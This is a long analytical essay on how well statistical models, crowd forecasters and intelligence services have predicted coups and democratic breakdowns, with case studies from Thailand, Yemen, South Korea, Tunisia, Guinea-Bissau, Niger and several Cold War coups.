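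Beger and colleagues built seven such models, each around a theme: leaders' characteristics, public discontent, global instability (loosely based on the Task Force's earlier model), protest, contagion from neighbours, conflict within the government, and finance. They averaged the seven forecasts, giving more weight to models that had predicted well in a calibration period and to those whose predictions differed from the others'. Much of their data on protests, threats and repression came from a database that software compiles from news reports.

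The contagion model had 68% of the weight in the average and the model of conflict within the government had 29%, while the other five models shared the rest. In the contagion model, whether a country was at risk depended mainly on its level of political terror, acts of resistance, population and nearness to an election. The timing depended on resistance and repression in neighbouring countries.

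At the threshold that Beger and colleagues considered best, recall was about 25% and precision about 50%. This precision is far higher than that of the yearly lists, but the comparison is unfair to the lists because a flagged month counted as correct if it was within six months of an irregular change, so several flags could be right about one event. The test period also had only eight months in which a country had an irregular change, so 25% recall amounts to two of them.

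### A hit in Thailand

The model's best-known success was the Thai coup of 22 May 2014. That same day, Predictive Heuristics' *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014) published the model's list for April to September, which ranked Thailand fourth at about 9%. The post presented this as evidence that very rare political events can be forecast.

The forecast is weaker evidence than it looks. Outsiders saw the list only after the coup, because the report was for the Task Force, which received it on 8 May. Thailand's Constitutional Court had removed the prime minister, Yingluck Shinawatra, the day before. The report says that this would count as an irregular leadership change, so the event it forecast had already happened when the Task Force received it. The model's data ended in March, so the removal could not have influenced the forecast, but a reader of the report on 8 May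 would have learned little about Thailand that newspapers had not already reported.

The public version of the report, compiled in 2018, also differs from the list in the post. It ranks Thailand fifth at 6%, and its notes on Libya mention fighting in July 2014, two months after the report was delivered. There's no reason to suspect anything improper, but a live forecast is valuable because nobody can change it afterwards, and a revised document can't by itself show what was originally forecast.

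The forecast gave a 9% chance of an irregular change within six months, about nine times the six-month base rate of roughly 1%. The revised forecast was about six times the base rate. That is still a useful signal, but a much weaker one than Beger described when a reader of the blog post asked why a forecast with a 91% chance of no change counted as a success. Beger's answer, that 9% was some 50 times the base rate, compared the six-month forecast with the one-month rate of about 0.17%.

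The same reader suggested looking at what happened in all 20 countries by the end of September. This is a better test, and the model does fairly well on it. The probabilities in the revised top 20 add up to 1.17, which implies about one irregular change among those countries. Thailand appears to be the only one that had an irregular change, so the model was about right on the number of events. It ranked Thailand near the top, but below Ukraine (28%) and Bosnia and Herzegovina (19%), which had none.

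A political scientist may not have needed a model to expect the coup in Thailand. Pepinsky (2014), in *Thailand's Most Recent Coup*, called it "not a huge surprise". Thailand was one of the most coup-prone countries in the world, and pressure had been building for a year.

### A miss in Yemen

The Task Force model failed in Yemen a few months later. Its forecasts for January to June 2015 ranked Yemen 33rd. Houthi rebels had taken the capital, Sana'a, in September 2014. President Hadi resigned in January 2015, withdrew his resignation in February and fled to Saudi Arabia in March. This was a rebellion, not a coup, but the model was meant to forecast events of this kind.

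*When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (Predictive Heuristics, 2015) is a frank account by the forecasters of what went wrong. Their main table listed seven countries, led by Burkina Faso at 5.8% and Egypt at 5.5%, and they expected a table like this to catch half of all irregular changes on average. A longer version added 25 countries to raise the expected share to 75%, and Yemen ranked one place too low to be included.

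The low rank was puzzling because Yemen had been third in the 2014 report. The forecasters tried to get the old result back and found that Yemen ranked higher only if three conditions held together:

- They used data from 2001 onwards, without the 1990s data they had since added.
- They used the 2014 versions of the seven models.
- They kept some doubtful figures for the share of Yemen's population excluded from power.

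The source for these last figures ended in 2010, and software had filled in the later years. For Yemen, the software had produced a jump from zero to around 20%. When the forecasters replaced this with the last real value, zero, Yemen's rank fell, so its third place in 2014 had depended partly on a data error. If Hadi had fallen from power in mid-2014, the model would have been credited with a correct forecast, and probably nobody would have looked for the error.

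The news database contains far fewer stories from the 1990s, so it records fewer protests and clashes for that decade, though there were not necessarily fewer in reality. The forecasters tried to correct for this by adding the total number of recorded events each month to every model, but they admit that this was probably not enough.

The model reacted to events in Yemen, which rose to ninth in the September 2014 forecasts after large protests in August. The Houthis took the capital in September. Yemen then fell back to around 30th as the crisis moved towards Hadi's resignation. The forecasters ran the January forecasts late, using data only up to December. They think it quite likely that data from January or February would have moved Yemen up, but by then Hadi had already resigned once.

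They concluded that the case did not justify systematic changes to the models. This seems reasonable, since adjusting a model to fit each miss is likely to make it worse. But the case also shows how fragile an individual country's rank is. Yemen's positions in 2014 and 2015 both depended partly on factors other than events in Yemen.

### The 2017 list and CoupCast

Ward and Beger returned to yearly coup forecasts in January 2017. Burundi ranked first, with a 12% chance of an attempt, followed by countries including Thailand, Turkey, the Central African Republic and Chad. Thailand's defence ministry dismissed the forecast for its country as unlikely. No attempt took place there, which was also consistent with the model's estimate of about a 10% chance.

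None of those five countries had an attempt in 2017. The year's best-known coup was in Zimbabwe, where the army detained Robert Mugabe in November and he resigned within a week. Zimbabwe had been 28th on Ulfelder's list four years earlier. Ward and Beger's probabilities also implied about five attempts worldwide, which they said was probably too many. The model was trained on decades with five to ten attempts a year, but there had been only two to four a year since 2001. They published the higher probabilities anyway, so anyone who took a figure like Burundi's 12% literally would have overestimated the risk.

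Commercial forecasters report similar results with less detail. *Anatomy of a coup* (2022), by the risk consultancy Maplecroft, says that virtually every country with a successful coup in the previous five years had been in the top 40 of the firm's instability index. Forty countries are about a fifth of the world, so this is much like Ulfelder's claim. The index also covers civil war and genocide, and many of the top 40 will have no coup.

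CoupCast was the most sustained attempt at monthly forecasts of coups alone. Curtis Bell developed it at One Earth Future, a non-profit, and Clayton Besaw and Matthew Frank later took over. It estimated each national leader's monthly risk of being overthrown in a coup. *Predicting Regime Change*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article based on Washington Post reporting, says the team used economic and social conditions, election schedules, and details of each leader, such as age and military background. The team trained one set of models on data from 1950–74 to predict 1975, then added that year's data and retrained them to predict 1976, and so on to the present. It combined these forecasts with those of a random forest, which was much more accurate than using either alone.

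The article credits CoupCast with predicting upheavals in Chad and Mali in 2021. Both had coups that year, but so did Guinea, Sudan and Myanmar, and two correct predictions mean little unless we know how many other countries had equally high forecasts. Mali was fairly easy to predict, because soldiers had taken power there only nine months earlier. Chad was harder, because its army installed the president's son after rebels killed the president in battle, and nobody could have predicted when that would happen.

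IGCC's *Reflecting on Coup Risk in Mali* reports that CoupCast showed a significant risk in Mali for a month in which the junta leader, Assimi Goïta, faced an alleged coup attempt. Some people suspected that the allegation served mainly to strengthen Goïta's hold on power. If they were right, there was no attempt, and the apparently correct forecast was a false alarm.

One Earth Future's director gave CoupCast away partly because he came to doubt that its forecasts could have a meaningful effect on policy. The project moved to the University of Central Florida in December 2021, and Jonathan Powell, of the Powell and Thyne coup list, now directs it from the University of Kentucky. In January 2026 its web page still listed a relaunch planned for spring 2025, which had apparently not happened. The estimates in the original data files stop in August 2021, partway through the wave of coups that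 began in Mali in 2020, so most of the most intense period of coups in two decades has no public monthly forecast to score.

### A crowd forecast of coups in Africa

A crowd forecasting platform asks many people for a probability, combines their answers and scores their accuracy. It does not need a dataset of past coups. In August 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether there would be a successful coup in Africa in the next six months (*Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa*, 2024), and kept the question open on a rolling basis. The question received 838 forecasts from 95 people.

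The rules differ a little from Powell and Thyne's definition. They also count self-coups and a government's refusal to leave after losing a fair election. A coup succeeds only if the new rulers hold power without immediate and significant resistance, whereas Powell and Thyne require them to hold it for seven days.

The platform scored the forecasts in periods. There was no successful coup in Africa until October 2025, so every forecast in the first seven periods turned out to be too high:

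| Last day of the period | Final forecast | Successful coup within six months? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2024 | 53% | No |
| 1 November 2024 | 51% | No |
| 1 December 2024 | 54% | No |
| 1 January 2025 | 49% | No |
| 1 February 2025 | 43% | No |
| 1 March 2025 | 45% | No |
| 1 April 2025 | 41% | No |
| 12 October 2025 | 28% | Yes |

On 12 October 2025, President Rajoelina said that a coup was under way in Madagascar and fled. An elite army unit took power, and its commander became the country's leader. The crowd's probability had fallen by almost half over the previous year and was at its lowest end-of-period value when the coup came, despite more than two weeks of mass protests in Madagascar.

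It's tempting to call this a failure, and the base rate at first seems to support that. The question's background text lists nine successful coups in Africa from 2020 to 2023: two each in Mali and Burkina Faso, and one each in Chad, Guinea, Sudan, Niger and Gabon. From August 2020 to August 2024, this is nine in eight half-years, or 1.125 per half-year. If coups arrive at random at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in six months is

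1 − e^(−1.125) = 68%

That is about two in three, more than twice the crowd's final figure. But the calculation starts in the month of the wave's first coup, which inflates the rate. It also assumes that the rate stayed constant, which was hard to believe by late 2025. After Gabon's coup in August 2023, over 25 months passed without another. At a rate of 1.125 coups per half-year, the probability of a gap that long is less than 1%. Either coups had become rarer or they come in clusters, and in both cases a forecast made during a quiet spell should be below two in three.

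It is harder to say how far below. Extending the period to October 2025 lowers the chance to 58%. The crowd's 28% corresponds to one successful coup about every 18 months. Predictive Heuristics found roughly one successful coup a year worldwide in 2010–19, which would give a 39% chance over six months if all of them had been in Africa. The crowd was therefore forecasting as if Africa had become as calm as it was in the 2010s, or calmer. That forecast was defensible after two years without a coup, but probably too low. Officers in Guinea-Bissau took power six weeks later.

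The Brier score, where lower is better, is more informative than the final forecast. The crowd averaged 0.27 over the eight end-of-period forecasts. A constant forecast of 68% would have scored 0.41, and a constant 39% would have scored 0.18. Always saying 50%, which takes no knowledge, would have scored 0.25, slightly better than the crowd. These comparisons could easily have come out differently, because the six-month windows overlap so much that the eight forecasts amount to little more than two separate tests. If Madagascar's coup had come in March 2025, most of the high forecasts would have been correct and the crowd would have scored very well.

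### Naming the country

RAND's question was also easier than the one the modellers tried to answer, because a forecaster could be confident of a coup somewhere in Africa without expecting one in Madagascar.

On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, users bet on *Which country will have a coup d'état during 2025*. The price of each answer works as a probability. One snapshot shows Syria first at 34%, followed by Haiti and Niger at 14% each. The 20 answers shown include "TrumpLand" at 5%, but not Madagascar or Guinea-Bissau, where the year's two successful coups took place.

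A thin market where nobody can lose real money is weak evidence about crowds in general. Still, its ranking contrasts with Ulfelder's 2013 list, which had Guinea-Bissau first and Madagascar fourth. The Manifold traders seem to have followed the news. Syria had just had a revolution and Haiti's government was losing ground to gangs, while Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau were rarely in the international press until shortly before their coups. A model built on income and past coups is unaffected by headlines, which can be an advantage, but it also misses new developments.

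On 17 November 2025, a month after Madagascar's coup, Metaculus, another forecasting platform, opened the question *Will there be a successful coup in Africa or Latin America* (2025), which covered the rest of the year. The 97 forecasters gave it a 30% chance. At the rate of 2020–24, Africa alone would have had a 24% chance of a successful coup in those six weeks, so 30% was sensible when coups seemed to be returning. Metaculus annulled the question on 19 November, about a week before Guinea-Bissau's coup, so the forecast has no score.

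That question also allowed bots, and its total included their forecasts. The question could have provided a little evidence on how well AI systems forecast coups, but the annulment removed that too.

In Metaculus' *US attacks Venezuela before 2026?*, forecasters gave a 24% chance of a successful coup in Africa or Latin America by 1 February 2026 if the United States attacked Venezuela, and 14% if it did not. The attack happened and the coup question resolved as yes. However, only six people had made a forecast, and a coup in West Africa would have counted even if it had nothing to do with Venezuela.

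## Forecasting self-coups and democratic breakdown

Coup data leave out self-coups, which are takeovers by someone who already governs, so models trained on the data are not built to warn of them. Forecasters who want to cover self-coups have mostly tried to predict something broader, a drop in how democratic a country is.

### V-Dem's forecasts of adverse regime transitions

The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) Institute in Gothenburg rates the world's political systems each year with the help of some 3,000 country experts. Morgan, Beger and Glynn (2019), in *Varieties of Forecasts*, used these ratings to forecast "adverse regime transitions". (Beger is the same Andreas Beger who forecast coups.)

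V-Dem classifies each country as a closed autocracy, electoral autocracy, electoral democracy or liberal democracy. An adverse regime transition is a fall to a lower category from one year to the next. The forecast is the chance of at least one such fall within two years.

This covers much more than self-coups. The examples in V-Dem (2019), the institute's yearly report, include Thailand's military coup of 2014 and Hungary's gradual loss of judicial independence and press freedom. It also leaves out some self-coups, because a closed autocracy has no lower category to fall to, and a leader can seize more power without moving the country into a different category. Still, most of the democracies that broke down in the decade to 2018 did so under a sitting government. V-Dem counts nine breakdowns, and attributes eight to gradual erosion and one, in Mali, to a sudden coup.

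The models draw on over 400 variables, including V-Dem's ratings, population, GDP, armed conflict, the political exclusion of ethnic groups, and Powell and Thyne's coups. The forecast is the simple average of three models:

- a logistic regression that shrinks the weights of unhelpful predictors towards zero;
- a random forest;
- a gradient-boosted forest, in which each new decision tree tries to correct the errors of the trees before it.

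With so many variables, it is hard to tell which ones drive a particular country's forecast, as V-Dem's *V-Forecast* page acknowledges.

To test the 2019 version, the researchers divided the data into seven parts and scored the models on each part after fitting them to the other six. They did this twice. The AUC-PR was 0.46, compared with about 0.04 for guessing. This kind of test can be too easy, but a later version did about as well when the researchers fitted it only to earlier years, scoring 0.45 in test forecasts for 2010–19.

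That looks like eleven times better than guessing, and far better than any coup model. Part of the advantage comes from the comparison with 4%, which is the rate in V-Dem's data as a whole. In 2017–18, 14 countries had a transition, or 8.3%. Measured against that rate, the result is much closer to the one for coups:

| Test forecasts | Base rate | AUC-ROC | AUC-PR | Times better than guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
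| Adverse transitions, 2017–18 | 0.083 | 0.807 | 0.372 | 4.5 |
| Coup attempts, 2010–19 (Beger and Ward) | 0.012 | 0.810 | 0.047 | 3.9 |

The two models rank countries about equally well. V-Dem's flags are correct much more often, mainly because an adverse transition within two years is about seven times as common as a coup attempt within one year.

### What happened to the listed countries

V-Dem's 2019 report also lists the ten countries that the method would have ranked highest for 2017–18, using only earlier data. Five of them had a transition, so precision was 50% and recall 36% (5 of 14). A random list of ten would have included fewer than one such country on average. Ulfelder's best list of coup risks, for 2012, had a precision of only 20%.

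One of the five hits was Albania, whose score on one index slipped from 0.80 to 0.79 and crossed the threshold between liberal and electoral democracy. Another was Togo, where the government had banned protests and imprisoned opposition leaders. The forecasters acknowledge that small changes near a threshold can count as transitions, but say that most of the five were substantial. A model can sometimes predict a crossing from how close a country is to a threshold, without any information about what the country's leader intends.

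The first live forecast, for 2019–20, listed the Philippines, Fiji, Mali, Hungary, Guatemala, Kosovo, Kyrgyzstan, Moldova, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Tanzania, in that order. V-Dem gave a 75% chance that at least two of them would have a transition. A year later, V-Dem (2020) listed both Hungary and Mali as electoral autocracies, so at least two appeared to have had one.

The next report, V-Dem (2021), changed the forecast's score. It dates Hungary's fall to 2018, before the forecast period began, and says that India became an electoral autocracy in 2019, whereas the previous report still narrowly classed it as a democracy. The ten countries did not include India. They also left out Chile, Portugal, Slovenia and South Africa, which the 2021 report names as having dropped from liberal to electoral democracy, though few people would call Portugal's drop a power grab.

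People can usually agree on the date of a coup, but identifying an adverse transition depends on experts' ratings, which can change after a forecast appears to have come true.

V-Dem later developed the Democratic Space Barometer to avoid the four broad categories. According to the *V-Forecast* project page, it forecasts large rises or falls in six areas, such as elections and the media, with a separate threshold for each. But the latest transition forecasts on V-Dem's site are for 2022–23, and its *Predicting Adverse Regime Transitions (PART)* code page describes the project as not under active development.

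Few researchers forecast self-coups specifically. *Forecasting Regime Breakdown*, Djuve's abstract for a 2025 conference talk, describes monthly forecasts that treat self-coups separately from coups, popular uprisings and government-led reforms. The models are trained on over 2,000 regime changes across more than 230 years. Djuve calls them "high-performing" but gives no scores in the abstract.

### South Korea's martial law

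V-Dem's 2021 report praised South Korea as one of the few liberal democracies ever to reverse a slide towards autocracy. At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Lawmakers voted 190–0 to end martial law, and it was over by 04:30, according to Wikipedia's *2024 South Korean martial law crisis*. GIGA (2025), a brief from a German research institute, calls the episode a self-coup.

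Kim Min-seok, a lawmaker in the opposition Democratic Party, had warned in August of martial law. Part of his evidence was public. BusinessWorld quotes him as saying that alumni of Yoon's school, the "Chungam faction", had for months held the posts needed to impose martial law and carry it out. In September he questioned one of them, Kim Yong-hyun, who was Yoon's choice for defence minister and held the post when Yoon declared martial law. The Korea Times' *Lawmaker says he's '100 percent certain' of second martial law declaration* (2024) reports that Kim Yong-hyun had said he would not go along with martial law even if the president ordered it.

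Most people dismissed the warning as "partisan banter", according to *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*, whose author did not expect martial law either. Quincy Institute's *South Koreans Know What Dictatorship Looks Like* adds that even Yoon's most ardent critics were sceptical.

Their disbelief was reasonable at the time. South Korea had not had martial law for over forty years, and opposition politicians have an interest in calling a president a would-be dictator. Suppose the chance of a declaration within a few months was 1 in 1,000, and the opposition would issue such a warning 90% of the time if there were a plan and 10% of the time if there weren't. The warning should have raised the probability to only about 0.9%. If the opposition would have issued it without a plan just 1% of the time, the probability would have been about 8%. The warning's credibility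 therefore depended mostly on how freely the opposition made such accusations.

Two days after the declaration, Kim Min-seok told a radio programme that he was "100 percent certain" there would be a second one, but there wasn't. Anyone who trusted this forecast because his first warning had been right would have been misled.

Experts can also overestimate threats to democracy. Bright Line Watch's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* examined 69 possible events that would have been bad for American democracy, averaging about 250 expert forecasts each. The experts gave these events higher probabilities than the rate at which they occurred. After the researchers pooled the forecasts and corrected for this pessimism, the results were remarkably accurate. Such a correction requires many past forecasts on similar questions, and South Korea had no comparable record of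 forecasts about martial law.

A former special forces commander has claimed that the opposition knew about Yoon's plan in advance and prepared for it, The Asia Business Daily reports. He led troops into the Assembly building the night Yoon declared martial law and the army later dismissed him, so he has reason to shift attention to the opposition. But before the declaration, Kim Yong-hyun told people around him that information seemed to be getting out, according to The Korea Times' *Former defense minister warned of leaks before martial law declaration, reports say* (2024). The newspaper suggests that this concern may have led the planners to act sooner.

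The United States, South Korea's main ally, said that Seoul had not notified it beforehand. This leaves open what American intelligence knew and whether officials had heard Kim Min-seok's warning and discounted it, as most Koreans did.

### What investigators say about the planning

In February 2026, a Seoul court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. The offence does not depend on how long he had planned it, and the dates for the start of the planning come from investigators, who have an interest in showing that it was deliberate:

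- **October 2023 at the latest.** This is the date given by the special counsel in Asia News Network's *South Korean ex-president Yoon Suk Yeol began preparations for martial law*.
- **November 2023.** A special counsel team settled on this date after questioning the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He reportedly said that Yoon had asked whether he would do anything he was told to, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon made preparations for martial law since late 2023*.
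- **The first half of 2024.** Investigators found signs that the military's counterintelligence command was preparing by then, as reported in The Korea Times' *Special counsel finds signs of martial law preparations since early 2024*.

These dates refer to different steps, so they could all be correct. If the earliest is right, preparations had been going on for about ten months when Kim Min-seok gave his warning and fourteen when Yoon acted.

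The special counsel also alleges that Yoon and his associates ran unusual military operations in October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. North Korea complained publicly that month about drones over Pyongyang. People could see that something was happening at the border, but had no good way to tell that it might be connected to a plan for martial law.

Officers plotting a coup usually have to hide their preparations, whereas a sitting president can often appoint commanders and order operations as part of the job. He has to hide only the purpose, and people who notice each step can still explain it innocently. Observers could have thought Yoon was simply giving jobs to friends, as many presidents do. Even an explicit threat may not make the purpose clear. According to the special counsel, Yoon told his party's leaders in November 2022, "I have emergency powers.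 I will sweep them all away", but at the time this could easily have passed for bluster.

Failures of this kind happen partly because people don't believe the evidence they have. More information would still have helped in South Korea, because Yoon's question to the chairman and the work inside the counterintelligence command were not public. Either would have been much stronger evidence than a list of his old schoolmates.

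### Tunisia in 2021

V-Dem's 2021 report ranked Tunisia first in the world for democratic improvement over the previous ten years. In July 2021, President Kais Saied dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament. The ranking described past progress and was not a forecast, but it shows that a decade of improvement can reveal little about what a president will do next. V-Dem's 2019 report had noted weak political parties in Tunisia and a government not fully independent of the military.

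A more specific sign came in May 2021, when the news site Middle East Eye published a leaked memo advising Saied to take sweeping powers under Article 80 of the constitution, which covers emergencies. He invoked that article two months later. This doesn't prove that he was following the memo, and a reader in May could not have known whether he would act on it, since presidents ignore plenty of advice.

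People disagreed about the purpose even afterwards. Saied said he was using his constitutional powers to rescue the state, and many Tunisians celebrated in the streets. His opponents called his move a coup, pointing out that Article 80 requires parliament to remain in session.

### Guinea-Bissau in 2025

It is disputed whether Guinea-Bissau's president staged the coup that removed him. On 26 November 2025, a day before the election results were due, President Umaro Sissoco Embaló told French media by phone that soldiers had deposed him. Goodluck Jonathan, a former president of Nigeria who was observing the election, called it a "ceremonial coup", and Senegal's prime minister, Ousmane Sonko, called it a sham. Both believed Embaló had arranged his own removal to prevent the publication of results that showed he had lost.

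The timing and aftermath fit this theory. The coup stopped the vote count, Embaló left the country unharmed, the general who took over was reputed to be his ally, and the new prime minister had been his finance minister.

But Embaló also lost the presidency and went abroad, which is a lot to give up for a staged coup, although he might have accepted it if he expected to lose the election anyway. The officers said they had acted to stop a plot to destabilise the country. The West African bloc ECOWAS treated their takeover as a real coup and suspended Guinea-Bissau. A president's allies sometimes turn on him, so the new rulers' links to Embaló are weak evidence that he was involved.

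The soldiers' movements cannot show whether the coup was staged, because a staged coup and a real one could look the same from the street. Evidence of what President Embaló and the officers had said to each other beforehand would be much more useful. A forecaster who rated Guinea-Bissau as likely to have a coup gets credit under the usual coding, but if Jonathan and Sonko are right, the threat came from the president.

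## What foreign intelligence services knew before coups

Intelligence services can sometimes get the kind of evidence that was missing in Guinea-Bissau, such as what officers said to each other before a coup. They recruit informers in foreign armies, intercept calls and trade information with other services. They may then give their government a risk warning that a country is prone to a coup, or a specific warning that identifies the plotters, their unit or the approximate date. Most of this material is secret, so the public knows about it mainly from inquiries, declassified files and the memoirs of people who gave or received the warnings.

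### Surprises

On 25 April 1974, Portuguese army officers overthrew a dictatorship that had lasted four decades. The coup was "a complete surprise to the CIA", according to *Most Important Points in the Secret Report About the Intelligence Services*, an article that the newspaper Information published in April 1976. The Pike Committee, which investigated the intelligence services for the US House of Representatives, wrote the secret report and gave this case the heading "the U.S. caught napping".

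There had been public signs of trouble. In February 1974, General António de Spínola published a book arguing that Portugal could not win its colonial wars by force, and in March a regiment set out for Lisbon in a failed revolt. These signs justified at least a risk warning, though not a forecast of the date.

The best-known failure of this kind came before the Iranian revolution. In August 1978, the CIA judged that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a pre-revolutionary situation. In late September, the Defense Intelligence Agency expected the shah to stay in power for another ten years. He left the country in January 1979.

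Robert Jervis, a political scientist who reviewed for the CIA why its analysts failed to foresee the shah's fall, found that they had expected him to use force if protests ever put him in serious danger, so they took his restraint as a sign that he felt safe. But he would also have held back if he could not bring himself to order a massacre, so his restraint did not show which explanation was right. The analysts could only have learned that they were wrong when it was too late to warn anyone.

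### Warnings about particular plots

In July 1958, King Hussein of Jordan, who had just uncovered a plot at home, warned the Iraqi chief of staff that officers were also plotting against Iraq's monarchy. According to Hussein's memoirs, the general thanked him and said Jordan had more to worry about than Iraq did. On 14 July, Iraqi officers seized Baghdad and killed their king. The coup also surprised the American government, which had regarded Iraq as one of its most dependable allies in the region.

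A service can also correctly expect a coup but be wrong about who will carry it out. In early 1967, American officials in Athens knew that senior Greek generals were considering a coup if the left looked likely to win the election in May. A group of colonels staged their own coup first, on 21 April.

Greek officers commanding the Cypriot National Guard overthrew President Makarios on 15 July 1974, on the orders of the junta in Athens. The Pike Committee was surprised that the CIA had overlooked clear signs of the coup, according to the summary in Information. At least one sign was public, because less than two weeks before the coup Makarios had accused Athens of conspiring against him and demanded that it withdraw those same officers. However, this could also have been taken as part of his long quarrel with Athens.

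The CIA's station in Santiago reported on 10 September 1973 that Chile's armed forces would launch a coup the next day, and they did. Yet President Nixon's daily intelligence brief on 11 September still described the officers as possibly lacking a coordinated plan. There is no sign that the CIA warned President Allende, whose government it had spent years trying to weaken.

The Soviet coup of August 1991 is one of the best-documented cases of a specific warning. In April, CIA analysts wrote that the heads of the army, the police and the KGB were preparing to use force in politics on a broad scale. On 20 June, the mayor of Moscow, Gavriil Popov, told the American ambassador, Jack Matlock, that a coup was being planned. In case the room was bugged, Popov wrote down the names of four plotters, including the prime minister, the defence minister and the head of the KGB. Matlock passed the warning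 to Mikhail Gorbachev without the names, and Gorbachev dismissed it.

All three men joined the committee that seized power on 19 August. Robert Gates, then the deputy national security adviser, later wrote that the president's brief of 17 August had warned that hardliners might act within days. The Soviet republics were due to sign a treaty on 20 August that would weaken the central government, which gave the plotters a deadline.

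The American government therefore had the names of plotters two months before the coup and an approximate date two days before. This information didn't help Gorbachev much. Only he could dismiss the men, and he had already heard Popov's warning. Popov had thought the danger immediate, so when no coup had come by July, his information would have looked like a false alarm.

In March 2004, a warning from South African intelligence stopped an armed plot to overthrow the president of Equatorial Guinea. South Africa tipped off Zimbabwe, whose police arrested the British mercenary Simon Mann and about 70 other men at Harare airport on their way there. The attack would not have counted as a coup attempt, because the attackers came from outside the state. It was also easier to detect than most coups, because Mann's men had to buy weapons, hire a plane and cross several borders, whereas a presidential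 guard is already armed and in the palace.

### Who knew what about Niger

Niger in July 2023 was under closer foreign observation than almost any other country that has had a coup. France had about 1,500 soldiers there and the United States about 1,100. The presidential guard detained President Mohamed Bazoum on 26 July, and French officials were soon arguing over whether anyone had foreseen the coup.

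President Macron blamed Bernard Emié, the head of France's foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, for failing to foresee the coup in Niger. "When you don't see anything coming, there's a problem", Macron said, according to Arab News' *French spy row as Macron accuses intelligence chief of failure over Niger coup* (2023), citing The Times. Emié replied that he had written a report in January on the situation in Niger.

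Emié's report is still secret, and how much credit he deserves for it depends on what he wrote. If he wrote that Bazoum's government was vulnerable, he gave a risk warning that required no secret sources, since Jay Ulfelder's public list had put Niger first in 2012.

*How US Fumbled Niger's Coup and Gave Russia an Opening* (Hinshaw, Faucon and Parkinson, 2023), a Wall Street Journal article, reports that American and French intelligence officers had long known that Bazoum planned to reshuffle his guard and that this was risky. The DGSE warned Paris. According to French and West African intelligence officials, neither France nor the United States took significant action.

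The main events, from these accounts and from Africa Confidential's *A coup foretold but not averted* (2023), were:

- **January.** Emié wrote his report.
- **April.** Bazoum replaced the army's chief of staff and the head of the gendarmerie, which made the presidential guard suspicious.
- **24 July.** Bazoum told an aide to draft a decree dismissing the guard's commander, General Abdourahamane Tchiani.
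- **26 July, 3 a.m.** Tchiani's men drove up to the palace, disarmed the security officers and trapped Bazoum in his safe room.
- **26 July, midnight.** Officers from several branches of the armed forces announced on television that they had taken power.
- **27 July.** The government had been due to discuss Tchiani's removal on this day, according to one of Africa Confidential's sources.

The services reportedly knew about the president's plan, which is different from knowing about a plot against him. A warning based on that plan would have identified the right unit and the likely trigger, making it far more specific than a country's high place in a coup-risk ranking. But nobody has shown that a foreign service knew Tchiani had decided to act.

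Foreign intelligence services may have had very little time to discover the plot. General Christophe Gomart, a former head of another French intelligence service, told The Times that Tchiani decided on the coup soon after learning that he was about to lose his job. If he learned this from the decree, the plot was about two days old when his men reached the palace. According to Africa Confidential, he also seems to have acted alone at first and won over the other commanders during the day. If both accounts are right, there were few conversations to intercept, and a report written in January would have predated the plot.

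The DGSE's deputy head made a similar argument to French MPs at a closed hearing in December 2023. According to the minutes, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 33* (2023), his service could not know what every officer in the Sahel was planning. It had identified the government as vulnerable each time in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, he said, but the coups grew so quickly out of local mutinies or one man's anger that they surprised even the people who carried them out.

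He compared an intelligence service to a thermometer, which can show that the temperature is rising but not when a spark will come. He said all the recent coups "without exception" had been anticipated in this sense, but no service, including the local, American and Russian ones, had predicted any of them precisely.

This is plausible, at least for Niger, but one would also expect a service under criticism to argue it. He had been in the job for only about two months and can hardly have known everything that the Russians knew. The claim to have anticipated every coup also cannot be scored without a list of the other governments that the DGSE considered vulnerable. Catching all the coups would be remarkable if it had warned about five countries, but roughly as impressive as the IMF model's result if it had warned about 25.

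The accounts are mostly compatible. The DGSE could have warned of the risk and known about the quarrel with the guard without knowing that the coup would come on 26 July. The exception is Macron's complaint that his spies had not seen "anything" coming, since the Journal's sources describe a warning that reached Paris. Gomart thought that Macron might have overlooked the DGSE's work, and blamed both politicians and the intelligence services.

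American officials do not seem to have expected the coup in Niger. The Christian Science Monitor's *In Niger, military takes control, with Moscow in the wings* quotes a State Department strategy from the previous year that called Niger "a linchpin for stability in the Sahel". The phrase describes Niger's importance to the region and is not a forecast. The same document detailed the country's severe economic and social problems. Washington was also short of people to notice a change, since it had no ambassador in Niger and a temporary official, who was about to hand over to another, was running the relevant desk at the National Security Council.

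Outside government, opinions differ on how surprising the coup was. In RUSI's *The Nigerien Coup That (Should Not Have) Surprised the World*, Beatriz de León Cobo writes that analysts and the international community were "completely unprepared". Africa Confidential reports that politicians in the capital and intelligence sources had speculated about Bazoum's overthrow for months. Both accounts can be true, because people can talk about a coup without preparing for one. The speculation is also weaker evidence of foresight than it seems, because soldiers had been grumbling since Bazoum took office in 2021.

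Macron believed that France could have saved Bazoum if it had known in time, but it is not obvious how. Bazoum already took the risk of a coup seriously enough to have recently renovated his safe room. According to Brookings, an American think tank, he also tried to reduce the danger from Tchiani by cutting the guard's budget and supposedly preparing to fire him, a plan Bazoum knew more about than any foreign service did. These precautions gave Tchiani a reason to act.

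A more specific warning could still have led Bazoum to bring some special forces back to the capital before he had the decree drafted. Some of his best were on missions in the desert, and the units in the capital were too lightly armed to storm the palace.

The French government replaced Emié on 20 December 2023, the same day as the hearing. Niger may not have been the reason. The Ministère des Armées praised his work and noted that he had led the DGSE for more than six years, an exceptionally long time.

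The cases so far compare as follows:

| Case | What foreign services had beforehand | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal, April 1974 | No warning from the CIA, despite public signs | Successful coup |
| Iran, 1978–79 | No warning; in August 1978 the CIA saw no revolution coming | Revolution |
| Niger, July 2023 | Risk warning in January; knowledge of the planned reshuffle of the guard | France and the US took no significant action; successful coup |
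| Cyprus, July 1974 | Signs pointing to the National Guard, which the CIA overlooked | Successful coup |
| Greece, April 1967 | Knowledge of a different plot, by generals | Colonels took power first |
| Iraq, July 1958 | Warning of a plot, from Jordan | Iraq's chief of staff dismissed it; successful coup |
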